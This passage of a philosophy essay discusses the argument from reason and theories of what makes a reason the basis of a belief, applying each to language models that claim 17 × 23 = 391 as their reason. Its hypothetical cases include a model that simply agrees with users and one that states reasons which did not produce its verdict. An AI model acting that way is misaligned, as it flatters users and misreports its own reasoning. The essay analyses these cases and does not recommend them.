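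Premise 1 is the basing requirement, which most epistemologists accept in some form. Physicalists, who hold that nothing exists over and above the physical, also accept premise 2. A physicalist who thinks that people have justified beliefs therefore has to reject premise 3 and show how reasons can matter even when physical causes fully explain a belief.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a short version of the argument in 1927. He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose his beliefs were true, and so no reason to suppose his brain was made of atoms. He later added that the laws of chemistry, not logic, would determine his opinions. He retracted the argument in a 1954 paper, "I Repent an Error".

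In *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, Karl Popper objects to the contrast between chemistry and logic on the grounds that a computer obeys the laws of physics but may still work in full accordance with the laws of logic. He nevertheless defends a revised version of Haldane's argument. He points out that people designed computers to follow logic, that two computers can follow the same logic however much they differ physically, and that a tiny physical difference can be enough to stop a machine from following it. He concludes that standards of logic are real but not physical, and that a materialist can't account for them. His observations show that a rule of logic is not the same thing as any particular machine's wiring, but they don't show that anything besides the wiring makes the machine follow the rule.

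In *The Paradox of Determinism* (1972), Aaron Snyder claims that physically sufficient causes, if they operated universally, "would leave no room for the conceptual sufficiency of reasons" (quoted in Knaster, *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, 1986). The premises of a valid proof are sufficient for its conclusion, and Snyder thinks they would have no role if a brain state were sufficient too. But the two are sufficient for different things. The premises, if true, guarantee that the conclusion is true, while the brain state guarantees that somebody believes it.

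### Anscombe's reply and Lewis's revision

The best-known version of the argument is in C. S. Lewis's *Miracles*, first published in 1947. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, attacked naturalism, the view that only nature exists and that everything in it happens because of something else in it. His original rule was that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to him at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. According to *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011), she agreed that naturalism in Lewis's sense was untenable but thought his argument against it was bad.

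Anscombe pointed out that natural causes are mostly non-rational rather than irrational. Paranoia is an irrational cause because it is known to produce unreasonable beliefs. If we learn that a man suspects his neighbour of theft because he is paranoid, we have reason to discount the suspicion. Learning that his neurons fired gives us no such reason, since neurons fire whenever anyone believes anything. Similarly, learning that a model agrees with whatever its users say would cast doubt on its verdict about 391, but learning that it multiplies large tables of numbers would not.

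She also distinguished two uses of "because", one for causes and one for grounds. According to the blog post *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), her main criticism was that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions and so don't compete. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, list a related complaint, that Lewis had failed to separate different types of "full" explanation. A full account of how a pen moved across a page would explain every mark in a written proof without settling whether the proof was valid, and nobody would call the account incomplete for that reason.

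Lewis accepted part of this. For the book's 1960 edition, he kept the first six paragraphs of the chapter and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones. He changed the chapter's title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism" and removed the word "irrational", which he had used twelve times. Smilde found that Lewis made the same correction in the next chapter but missed some later places that needed it.

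Lewis used Anscombe's distinction between causes and grounds to improve his own argument. In his example, eating lobster yesterday caused Grandfather's illness today, while the fact that he hasn't got up yet is a ground for believing he is ill, since staying in bed didn't make him ill. Lewis granted that the two relations are different, then asked what a ground has to do with anyone's coming to hold a belief. He argued that a belief is an event and so must have a cause, and that for reasoning to be worth anything, the grounds must somehow help bring the belief about.

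Lewis answered that one thought can cause another when the thinker sees that the first is a ground for the second. Being a ground isn't enough, he argued, or anyone who thought "This is glass" would at once draw every inference that follows from it. A naturalist can agree with this. But Lewis also held that the truth known must determine an act of knowing, and that naturalism leaves no room for this. He compared knowledge to hearing, since a ringing in the ears is not hearing if a cold fully explains it.

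That comparison can be used against him. When someone hears a bell, physical causes may explain the whole experience, from the moving metal to the air, the eardrum and the nerves. The person still hears the bell, because it is one of those causes. Ringing caused by the cold is not hearing, because the cold explains it without any bell. By analogy, a physical explanation of a belief would discredit the belief only if it left out whatever makes the belief reasonable.

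Lewis also claimed that a conclusion without a ground could be true only by a fluke. A critique on the secular website Internet Infidels contains a fair objection to this claim. The early-verdict model isn't reasoning when it applies its crude rule about odd three-digit numbers, but the rule is right about two times in three, which isn't pure luck.

Anscombe later thought the revised chapter was a real improvement on both Lewis's first version and her own paper. But in 1981 she wrote that the question of how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief still had no answer.

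### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson gave an influential answer in 1963, arguing that people's reasons for acting are causes of their actions. Suppose a councillor has two reasons to vote for a new bridge: it would shorten people's journeys, and her brother owns the firm that would build it. She votes for it, but only for her brother's sake. Both reasons favour the vote and she is aware of both, so those facts don't determine which one she acted on. Davidson held that she acted on the reason that caused her to act.

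*The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply* (Moore 2022) illustrates the same point with Samir, a hiker who is pulling a man up from the edge of a cliff when he recognises him as a bitter enemy. While Samir is considering whether to let him fall, his strength gives out and he loses his grip. He had a reason to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Many epistemologists similarly distinguish having a reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. If a user tells a model that 391 is not prime and also pastes in the factors, the model could agree on the basis of the user's statement or the factors. On the causal view, the basis is whichever of them causes it to agree. But causing a belief isn't quite enough to make something its basis, as Plantinga's example of the dropped tea showed.

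Robert Nozick points out that causes may work through reasons. A teacher can cause a pupil to believe that 391 is not prime by showing her that 17 × 23 = 391. A hypnotist might cause the same belief while bypassing the pupil's understanding. Both cause the belief, but only the teacher does so by giving the pupil a reason. One can therefore object to the hypnotist's method without objecting to causes in general.

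Davidson's view explains how a ground can affect what someone believes. A thinker's grasp of the logical relation between the factors and the conclusion can be an event, or a state that has effects, even though the relation itself isn't an event. But Davidson's view also makes Anscombe's reply harder to maintain in its simplest form, because if reasons are causes, they seem to compete with physical causes.

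### One belief with two explanations

Peter van Inwagen gives an example of a belief with both sorts of cause. Phoebe believes that Lewis fought in the First World War because she believes that his autobiography says so and that autobiographies can be trusted on matters where a lie would be easy to detect. If determinism is true, the state of the universe billions of years ago also caused her belief about Lewis, but it did so by causing those other beliefs, which are still her reasons.

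The harder case is a brain state that exists at the same time as the reason. Moore considers Tran, who believes that Socrates is mortal because all humans are mortal and Socrates is human. A state of Tran's brain is sufficient for the belief. Moore examines three ways of saying that Tran's reason also causes or explains the belief, and rejects all three.

On the simplest, reductive form of physicalism, Tran's reason is identical to the brain state, so when the state causes his belief, his reason does too. Moore objects that we can always ask which of the state's properties caused the belief. A green pear tips a scale because of its mass, not its colour. Similarly, the brain state seems to have its effects because of its electrical and chemical properties, regardless of what it means. Davidson responded that events simply have effects, and that it makes no sense to say they have them because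 of one property rather than another. That isn't very satisfying, because we understand what it means to say that the pear's mass matters and its colour doesn't.

Moore adds that an electrochemical process is not rational, so a belief caused only by such a process can't be known, even if the process is identical with a reason. His argument doesn't establish this. A complete chemical analysis of a ten-pound note wouldn't include its value, but the note would still be worth ten pounds. Similarly, if the brain state really is Tran's reason, then a reason caused his belief, even though the chemistry of his brain can be described without mentioning reasons.

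Nonreductive physicalists say that the reason is distinct from the brain state but guaranteed by it. Moore's objection relies on Jaegwon Kim's principle that an event can't have more than one sufficient cause at a time, unless independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning and a dropped match both set fire to a barn. Tran's brain state is already a sufficient cause of his belief, so his reason contributes nothing to causing it. The brain state's guarantee of the reason doesn't make the reason a cause. If apples cost fifty cents each, they are guaranteed to cost less than sixty million dollars, but that isn't why Imelda spends her two dollars on four of them.

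Moore also thinks that, on this view, it is a remarkable coincidence that Tran's reasons fit his conclusion. If the physical process alone produces the conclusion, Tran would have concluded that Socrates is mortal even if that process had come with the belief that mice like cheese. The nonreductive physicalist replies that the same brain state couldn't have come with a different belief. Moore then asks what would happen in an impossible world where it did. It is hard to see why that should trouble the physicalist, any more than a world where H₂O isn't water should trouble a chemist. A better question is why brains developed so that their states follow one another in sensible ways. Alvin Plantinga addresses a version of this question in his argument about evolution.

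The remaining proposal is that Tran's belief has both a physical explanation and an explanation in terms of reasons, whatever the metaphysics. David Kyle Johnson defends this by pointing out that Kim excluded only a second explanation that was independent of the first. An explanation in terms of reasons depends on facts about the brain, so Kim's original principle allows it. Moore proposes dropping the word "independent" from the principle, so that no event can have more than one complete explanation. He argues that once we have a complete physical explanation, we don't need another.

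The revised principle is too strong. In one of the examples Moore discusses, a baby in a bath cries because the water is too hot. A chemist might say instead that the molecules' average kinetic energy had passed a certain threshold. Moore grants that we can explain the same event in many ways, and says only that the extra explanations could in principle be left out. But an explanation we could leave out may still be true. To justify Tran's belief, his reason must have helped produce it, which is possible even if a complete account of the belief could leave the reason out.

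### Whether the meaning of a reason matters

Even if that objection fails, Moore's pear still raises the problem that a brain state could have its effects because of its physical properties, with its meaning as irrelevant as the pear's colour. This seems even easier to imagine of a language model, since a chip would process voltages the same way whether they stood for prime numbers or for nothing.

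Another of Moore's examples suggests a reply. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things, and she pecks at a red triangle. Any red triangle is also "red or infrared", but she doesn't peck because of this broader property. Suppose the triangle is scarlet. Being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's principle being red seems to have played no causal role. That is the wrong result, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Her pecking depends on the triangle being red, not on its exact shade, a point Stephen Yablo has made using a pigeon of the same name.

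Christian List and Peter Menzies develop a similar idea into an account of causation, which Moore describes. Roughly, a cause is something that makes the difference to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs in the nearest alternatives where the cause occurs and doesn't occur in the nearest alternatives where the cause is absent. Tran's reason can pass this test, but his exact brain state may fail it, because if a few neurons had fired slightly differently he would still have had the same reason and drawn the same conclusion. Moore objects that this account makes the reason a cause only by denying that the brain state is one. A physicalist can reply that the brain state was still sufficient for the belief, just as scarlet was sufficient for the peck, even though a less specific feature made the difference.

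The same applies to the factoring model. Its exact computation can vary a little with server traffic without changing the verdict. But the verdict does depend on whether the model finds a factor. It finds one for 391 and none for 397, so its verdicts on the two numbers differ. The early-verdict model's answer doesn't depend on factors in this way, although its circuits are just as physical. The argument from reason doesn't distinguish between the two models, even though this difference matters to whether either has a justified belief.

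A critic could still object that the difference comes from a pattern in the activations, not from what the pattern means. The strength of this objection depends on what gives a pattern its meaning. If a state represents a factor partly because the system uses it to decide whether numbers are prime, then its meaning is closely tied to its causal role. If meaning comes from somewhere else, such as an outside observer's interpretation, it is much less clear that the meaning has any effect. This question is also unresolved for human brains.

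### The charge that determinism defeats itself

Haldane's remark about atoms applies the argument to people who accept its physical premise. If no belief with a full physical explanation is justified, then nobody is justified in believing that all beliefs have such explanations. Philosophers have made the same objection to determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines as the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. According to Knaster's summary of the objection, any successful argument for determinism would undermine rationality and justification, including the justification for believing in determinism. Epicurus made an early version of the objection, though his was about freedom.

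*Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2019) distinguishes two ways a belief can defeat itself. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, his believing it makes it false. If he comes to believe that he will form no justified belief today, he might be right, but then he isn't justified in believing it. The determinist's belief is supposed to defeat itself in the second way. If it is true, no one can be justified in believing it, so this argument would not show that determinism is false.

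A determinist could answer this criticism by admitting that if determinism is true there is no reason to believe it, and adding that it may be false, in which case there could be reasons to believe it. Chevarie-Cossette replies that if we know a claim is either false or unsupported by reasons, we have no reason to believe it. Any reason we might have would be misleading, since it could exist only if the claim were false. He compares this to being offered a beer that you know is either tepid or weak. You can decide against drinking it without finding out which it is.

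Chevarie-Cossette's principle may need to be weaker. Suppose Mike sees a newspaper headline about flooding in Hackney and then learns from a more reliable forecast that the weather there is sunny. He may still have some reason to believe that it is raining, though no longer a sufficient one. Chevarie-Cossette discusses this objection as it applies to his main target, the error theory, which holds that there are no reasons to believe or do anything. He allows that we may have some but not sufficient reason to believe that theory, and argues that this would be little help to its defenders. It is unreasonable to believe something on grounds that one knows to be misleading, even if those grounds count for a little. The same reasoning would apply to determinism if its truth did rule out reasons for believing it.

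So a sound version of the charge would show that the belief in determinism was unsupported, but it would take another premise to show that determinism was false. Popper likewise says that materialism may be true, though he thinks nobody can support it by rational argument. Lewis goes further because he assumes that people do reason well. If some human beliefs are justified, and no belief with a full physical explanation is, then physical causes can't fully explain all human beliefs. Smilde describes the revised chapter as moving in this direction, from the threat that reason might not work to the question of what best explains the fact that it does.

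The determinist can accept that people reason well and reject the claim that physical causes exclude reasons. The charge that determinism is self-defeating depends on that claim, so it can't independently support it. If physical causes did prevent beliefs from being justified, then in a determined world the belief that determinism is false would be unjustified too. Unlike the belief in determinism, though, it wouldn't imply its own lack of justification if it were true.

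A model could be in Tommy's position if it wrote, "I have no justified beliefs, because matrix multiplication explains everything I write." If its argument were sound, the model wouldn't be justified in believing the conclusion. A reader could still ask whether the premises were true and the conclusion followed. But if she thinks physical processes fully explain her own beliefs, she can't accept the argument's general principle without facing the same difficulty.

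### Applying the argument to models but not to brains

Someone could apply the argument from reason to models but not to people by denying, as Lewis did, that physical causes fully explain human beliefs. He thought that divine reason illuminates the human mind and frees it from non-rational causes as far as knowledge requires. On that view, a person can believe that 391 is not prime because of its factors, but a machine made entirely of physical parts can't. The argument then depends on a claim about human beings that physicalists reject and that no discovery about how language models work would establish.

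Moore draws a different contrast between brains and computers. He says that a computer's hardware isn't sufficient for its outputs, because it constantly receives input from software and users, and that it produces the right outputs only because people engineered it to. But a running program is physically present as states of the machine, and a user's typing is a physical cause too. If we count those causes, the physical explanation of an output is no less complete than that of Tran's belief. Engineering also explains a language model's correct outputs less directly than a calculator's, because people designed the network and its training but needn't have written a procedure for testing primes into its weights.

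Another possible difference between people and models rests on the claim that only mental states can be reasons for belief. Moore quotes the epistemologist Ian Evans, who finds it strongly counter-intuitive that anyone could base a belief on a brain tumour or a cup of tea. If models have no mental states, then people can meet this requirement but models can't. The objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on whether models' outputs have physical causes. A sceptic about machine minds would have to defend it with the same arguments that sceptics already use to deny that models have beliefs.

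Sampling doesn't free a model from physical causation either. Moore points out that his argument concerns physical causes whether or not they are deterministic. Lewis mentions the theory that individual particles move at random and suggests that this would open nature to something outside it, but he doesn't base an argument on the idea. The draws in a language model are usually only pseudo-random, and even a truly random event wouldn't amount to seeing that a conclusion follows.

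Sampling can, however, affect whether a particular answer depends on a reason. Suppose a model that has done no working gives "prime" and "not prime" equal probability, and the draw selects "not prime". John Turri gives a similar example of a juror who hears ample evidence of the defendant's guilt but believes him guilty because of a coin flip. If the model instead finds the number's factors, and this raises the probability of "not prime" to 0.99, the factors explain why that answer was likely, even though they didn't guarantee it. The model would still answer "prime" in about one run in a hundred, and the factors wouldn't support that answer.

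A draw can also select a step in the working. When checking whether 391 is prime, one run might try dividing by 17 and another might stop at 13. A person can be lucky in the same way if she tries 17 only because it is her house number. Luck explains why she thought of 17, but once she has done the division, she has a good reason to believe that 391 is not prime.

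## What makes a reason the one a belief is based on

Turri's *Believing For a Reason* opens with a juror who has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty but believes it because a coin lands heads. Philosophers disagree about what would have to be different for her belief to be based on the evidence.

Turri thinks a belief is based on a reason only if that reason causes it, much as Davidson thought that people act on whichever reason causes them to act. In Turri's example, a master butcher sees a scale read 25 pounds and can also tell the weight of the meat by eye, but he forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Something must explain why it is that one, and the natural explanation is that it made a difference to what he believed and the other didn't. On this view, the reason a belief is based on is whatever produces or sustains the belief, which may not be the reason the believer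 states.

The three models from the earlier example all give 17 × 23 = 391 as their reason for concluding that 391 is not prime, but on the causal theory their verdicts have different bases. The factoring model's verdict is based on the multiplication, the early-verdict model's on the fact that 391 is an odd three-digit number, and the agreeing model's on the user's assertion. The early-verdict model could be a mixed case. The multiplication can't have produced a verdict that came before it, but once written, it is part of the input for everything the model writes next. If the model would now keep its verdict even after someone persuaded it to abandon its crude rule about odd three-digit numbers, the multiplication has started to sustain the verdict too.

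### Good reasons used badly

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* uses two more jurors to show that basing a belief on good reasons isn't always enough to justify it. Miss Proper and Miss Improper both know that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper also thinks the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, but only because of a tea-leaf reading. Both jurors base their belief in his guilt on the same four facts, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified.

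One could object that the tea leaves are an extra, bad reason, so Turri adds a case with no extra reason. Mr. Ponens and Mr. F.A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses the ordinary rule that takes us from "if $p$, then $q$" and "$p$" to "$q$". Lacy uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises. His rule would also have let him conclude that the Spurs would lose, so his belief isn't justified.

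A model could have Lacy's problem. Suppose a model finds the factors of 391 but has learned to call a number composite whenever 17 appears in its working. The multiplication does cause its verdict on 391. But when it checks 397, it writes that 17 leaves a remainder of 6 and wrongly calls 397 composite too. An experiment on 391 alone could correctly show that the factors produced the answer without revealing that the model had used them badly.

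### Deviant causes

The main difficulty for causal theories is that a cause of a belief need not be a reason for it. In Plantinga's example, someone sees Sylvia, drops their tea on their leg, and comes to believe that the leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but isn't a reason for it. Kevin McCain's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to count only direct causes. Roughly, a cause is direct if changing it would still affect the belief when everything else relevant is held fixed. Seeing Sylvia doesn't count because it affects the belief only through the spill and the pain. This solution also excludes the early steps in a long chain of reasoning. If Sally infers $q$ from $p$ and then $t$ from $q$, her belief in $t$ is not based on $p$. McCain accepts this but says that the belief still depends on $p$. Similarly, if a model writes twenty lines of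 working, the early lines might not be part of the basis of its answer.

Even a direct cause of a belief may not be a reason the belief is based on. In Turri's example, a malfunction in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Turri instead proposes that a reason is one of your reasons for a belief if and only if its causing the belief manifests at least one of your cognitive traits. These are habits of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting your eyes, taking people's word for things, or reasoning in a particular pattern, even a fallacious one. He illustrates what it is to manifest a trait with two cases. A baby knocks over a glass, which breaks because it is fragile, and a dinner guest knocks a carafe off the table, which Turri catches because it is fragile. Fragility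 helps to explain both outcomes, but only the breaking manifests it.

Wilt has no habit of moving from lettuce to football. Plantinga's tea drinker has a habit of believing he is in pain when he is, and that habit operates at the last link of the causal chain. But he has no habit of moving from Sylvia's presence to the belief that he is in pain, so the causal relation as a whole doesn't manifest a trait.

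All three models meet Turri's condition. Dividing by small primes, calling odd numbers composite and deferring to users are all habits, so each verdict has a basis, though the bases differ. The condition is harder to apply to flukes. If the word "lettuce" in an earlier message happens to tip a model's answer about 391, it will shift the probabilities the same way whenever the network performs exactly the same computation on the same text, but a disposition that exists for only one input is hardly a habit. Researchers can sensibly test for a habit by rewording the prompt and changing the number to see whether the effect persists.

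### What would have happened otherwise

Marshall Swain tried to loosen the causal requirement. On his theory, a reason that didn't cause a belief can still be a basis for it if the reason would have caused the belief in a situation where the actual causes were missing but the reason and the belief were both still there.

Turri replies with an example from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox beat the Yankees 2–0, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. If Schilling hadn't pitched, Martinez would have, and the Red Sox would still have won. But Martinez made no difference to this victory. Now suppose that a user tells the agreeing model that 391 is not prime and pastes in the factors. The model goes by the user's verdict, although the factors would have led it to the same conclusion without the verdict. Swain's theory counts the factors as part of the conclusion's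 basis, even though they played no part in producing it. For the same reason, if researchers delete the user's verdict and the model still answers correctly, they have shown that it can answer without the verdict, but not whether it relied on the verdict when it was there.

A case that Turri adapts from Joseph Tolliver causes more trouble for Swain's theory. In one version, Mallory sees that the office light is on and believes that it is on if and only if Priya is at work, so she infers that Priya is at work. If Mallory had believed that the light was on without having seen it, her belief about Priya would have supported that belief. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief about the light is based on her belief about Priya, which reverses her actual reasoning.

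According to Ian Evans's dispositional theory, a belief is based on a mental state if and only if the believer is disposed to revise the belief when she loses that state. This is attractive for models because researchers can take a reason away. They could edit the factoring model's working to say that 17 leaves a remainder. The model would then try 19, find no factor and answer that 391 is prime. The early-verdict model would keep its answer after the same edit, and the agreeing model would change its answer only if the user did. But a factoring model might fall back on the crude rule whenever its search failed. It would then still answer "not prime" without the factors, even though they had produced its original answer.

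Evans also has to deal with a case in which a brain tumour links a man's belief that he was born in Colorado to his belief that Lynn Hill was the first to free climb the Nose route of El Capitan. If he lost the Colorado belief, he would lose the climbing belief too, but the first isn't his reason for holding the second. Evans answers that the change wouldn't come from the man's system for revising beliefs. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, points out that the tumour might have altered that system, so Evans needs to add that the system is working properly.

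### Believing that the reason is a good one

Some philosophers hold the doxastic theory, on which, if you believe two things and judge that one is good evidence for the other, the first is thereby among your reasons for believing the second. The best-known case in its favour is Keith Lehrer's, from 1971. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows his client is innocent, and recognises that it is correct. But he and everyone else badly want the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and this desire is so strong that only his faith in the cards, and not the reasoning, can make him believe the client is innocent.

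Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows that his client is innocent. If so, his belief must be based on the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't cause it. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. To the extent that he clearly imagined the lawyer believing only because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to call the belief justified. Bondy and Carter write in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that the case has divided epistemologists ever since.

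Turri gives his own counterexample to the doxastic theory. Martin believes that there is water under the surface of Mars, and that the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges both to be good evidence of life elsewhere, but he is exhausted, and only the second belief has any effect on him. If the theory were true, nobody could recognise two good reasons for a belief and base the belief on only one of them, as people surely can.

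It is easy to describe a model that sees a proof but is not influenced by it, though such a person may be hard to imagine. If asked whether 17 × 23 = 391 shows that 391 is not prime, the agreeing model may correctly say that it does. If that answer expresses a judgment, then on the doxastic theory the factors are among the model's reasons. The theory gives the same result for the early-verdict model. But the agreeing model would have called 391 prime if the user had, which seems a good reason to side with Goldman. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) mentions a related account that appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. Applied to models, this account would almost automatically treat a stated reason as the operative one, and a rationalisation could count as the real basis of a belief just because it was the model's standard reply.

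Ru Ye combines the causal and doxastic ideas. In her view, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief because the believer thinks the reason supports it. The lawyer and the agreeing model don't meet this condition, because their opinion of the good reason has no effect on their verdict. The condition may be too strict, though. Korcz's *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (1997) describes a bar whose subliminal messages cause customers to believe that it sells hot pretzels. A customer who responds reliably to such messages might plausibly know about the pretzels, even though he doesn't know he received a message and so has no opinion about what it supports.

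### A capacity for responding to reasons

Jewell thinks causal theories fail because they treat the ability to believe for reasons as just another habit. His example against Turri is Patrick, who tends to think badly of himself and his relationships when he is distraught. Today he is distraught and believes it isn't worth getting out of bed. His distress causes the belief and manifests a standing disposition, but it isn't his reason for the belief. Ann is a harder case. She has a compulsion to believe that people are her friends whenever she believes something bad about them. When she decides that her boss Prabha is rude, she finds herself believing that Prabha is her friend. She sincerely denounces the compulsion but can't stop it. Jewell concedes that the story can be read so that Prabha's rudeness really is Ann's reason, though a terrible one. On the reading he intends, her belief that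 Prabha is rude merely sustains her belief that Prabha is her friend, much as a brain lesion might.

His own theory is that believing for a reason is successfully exercising a capacity to sustain one belief with another. The capacity must have the function of making beliefs sensitive to good reasons, so that a person would give up a belief if the reasons for it stopped being sufficient. Sweating has the function of cooling the body even though it sometimes fails to, and in the same way someone can exercise this capacity and still believe for a bad reason. Ann's compulsion has no such function, and it still wouldn't have one if she learned to switch it on deliberately because she enjoyed having more friends.

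The theory most obviously leaves out beliefs based on something other than a belief. If Brandon believes an object is red because he sees it, the basis is his experience, which isn't a belief. Jewell therefore sketches a broader account that also covers perception, memory and testimony, in which the capacity must have the function of creating or sustaining true beliefs. The case of the agreeing model requires this broader account, because the basis is something the model read in a message.

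On either version, we have to know what a mechanism is for. The factoring model's search drops the conclusion "not prime" when it finds no factors, which is at least the right pattern. The early-verdict model might be badly exercising a capacity for tracking reasons, or it might have only a shortcut that was never part of such a capacity. If deference survived in training only because people like agreement, its function is to please them, and the agreeing model doesn't believe for any reason. On the causal theory, its reason would be that the user told it so. Jewell argues that human thinking can have a biological function, such as helping us survive, as well as a cognitive one. A defender of models can similarly say that a mechanism trained to win approval might also have the function of tracking reasons, but would need to explain what gave it that second function.

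### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Ye's theory of basing resembles a condition that Paul Boghossian places on inference. As *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains, Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it. The condition separates inference from cases where one thought merely triggers another, as when "Paris" brings "France" to mind. A thinker can be wrong about what her premises support, so bad inferences still count as inferences.

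Boghossian's condition threatens a regress if taking premises to support a conclusion is a further belief. The factoring model would then believe that 17 × 23 = 391, and also that this fact shows 391 is not prime. To reach its verdict, it has to put the two beliefs together, which looks like another inference. The condition then requires it to take the two beliefs together to support the verdict. That adds a third belief to combine with the others, and so on. The model would never conclude that 391 is not prime, and neither would a person in its place.

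The way out of the regress is to deny that taking the premises to support the conclusion is another premise. Boghossian says that this taking doesn't require thoughts about one's own thoughts and may be more like an intuition. That stops the regress if the intuition can lead the thinker to the conclusion without a further inference. But if a mental state can do that, it is fair to ask why the premises couldn't have done it without the intuition.

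Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that they can. Their "bare inferential transition" has three conditions. The states involved must be built out of parts, roughly as sentences are. A rule built into the system must apply to them because of how those parts fit together, for example:

$$F(x),\quad \text{if } F(x) \text{ then } G(x)\ \ \Rightarrow\ \ G(x)$$

Nothing else may intervene to produce the transition. The rule is sensitive to the form of the thoughts, not to what $F$ and $G$ stand for. It is built in if it would describe every transition in its scope were the system to make no slips, even if the real system slips constantly. The thinker doesn't consult the rule or hold any opinion about it, so no regress starts. The rule can also be a bad one.

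The factoring model infers in this sense if its network moves from "$n$ is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1" to "$n$ is not prime" because of that structure, whatever $n$ is. The early-verdict model may also be inferring, but from "$n$ is odd and has three digits", and the agreeing model may be inferring from "the user says that $p$". A model that says "composite" whenever it sees 17 isn't inferring, because "17 divides it" and "17 leaves a remainder" have the same effect on it. Boghossian's condition is stricter. It requires even the factoring model to take the factors to settle whether $n$ is prime, and the model could write "therefore" without doing so.

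### Whether models infer or only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate. They mention research from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that networks of this type make limited use of structured symbols, but they base their argument on how people can change what a model does. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison caused the vomiting. An association like this weakens through extinction, when the cue repeatedly appears without what it was paired with, or through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the cue, but not through reasons. So a transition between states is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it.

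Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways of changing a model's behaviour. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after further training on Wikipedia, which looks like extinction. When human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops saying it, which looks like counterconditioning. Changing the temperature doesn't target any particular transition. The remaining way is conversation, in which users do seem to offer reasons. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, a model asked what goes with 4 can work out that the answer is 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they think a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation. On this view, a user's message can't become a belief, and a model can't conclude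 anything for a reason it doesn't believe.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments, as well as standing beliefs, as thoughts, and a passing judgment needn't be in the weights. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that a model can form opinions within a single conversation. The part about training isn't decisive either, because a teacher who marks wrong answers is conditioning her pupils, and they may still come to know long division.

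A better test would use good and bad objections. If a model gives 13 × 31 = 391 as its reason, a user can point out that the product is 403. If it gives 17 × 23 = 391, a user can insist that the product is 401. A model that infers should withdraw its reason only in the first conversation, while a model that just agrees with the user would withdraw it in both. Passing wouldn't convince everyone that a model infers, because it could have learned to associate good objections with retractions. That possibility would matter less to Cameron Buckner, who thinks inference is itself a refined kind of association. His example is a group of lions that have learned that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to hunt, is safe prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed. When a lioness judges that a particular giraffe is in that situation, he counts her judgment as an inference, though she follows no formal rule.

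The theories call for different evidence about the factoring model's "because 17 × 23 = 391":

| Theory | What it demands of the model | What would show that the model meets the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, in Turri's version | The factors cause or sustain the verdict through a stable habit | Changing only the multiplication changes the verdict, and does so for other numbers and wordings |
| Direct cause | The factors affect the verdict without intermediate steps | Changing the factors changes the verdict while researchers hold the other working and activations fixed |
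| Counterfactual | The factors would have caused the verdict if its actual cause hadn't | With the actual cause blocked and the factors still present, the factors produce the verdict |
| Dispositional | The model would revise the verdict on losing the factors, through the proper working of whatever revises its beliefs | The verdict goes when researchers remove the factors, and the mechanism responsible also revises other beliefs sensibly |
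| Doxastic | The model judges that the factors support the verdict | It says so when asked, and its activations contain a matching judgment |
| Causal and doxastic combined | That judgment is what makes the factors cause the verdict | Suppressing the judgment inside the network stops the factors from having any effect |
| What the believer would say | The model would offer the factors in defence of the verdict | It does so when asked |
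| Capacity, in Jewell's version | The mechanism has the function of making beliefs sensitive to good reasons | Good objections change the verdict and bad ones don't, and the mechanism's history shows that this is what it is for |
| Taking condition | The model takes the factors to support the verdict when it draws it | A state representing that support helps to produce the verdict without serving as another premise |
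| Bare inferential transition | A built-in rule leads from the factors to the verdict because of their structure | Researchers find the rule at work in the network, and it carries over to unfamiliar numbers and invented terms |

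## Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

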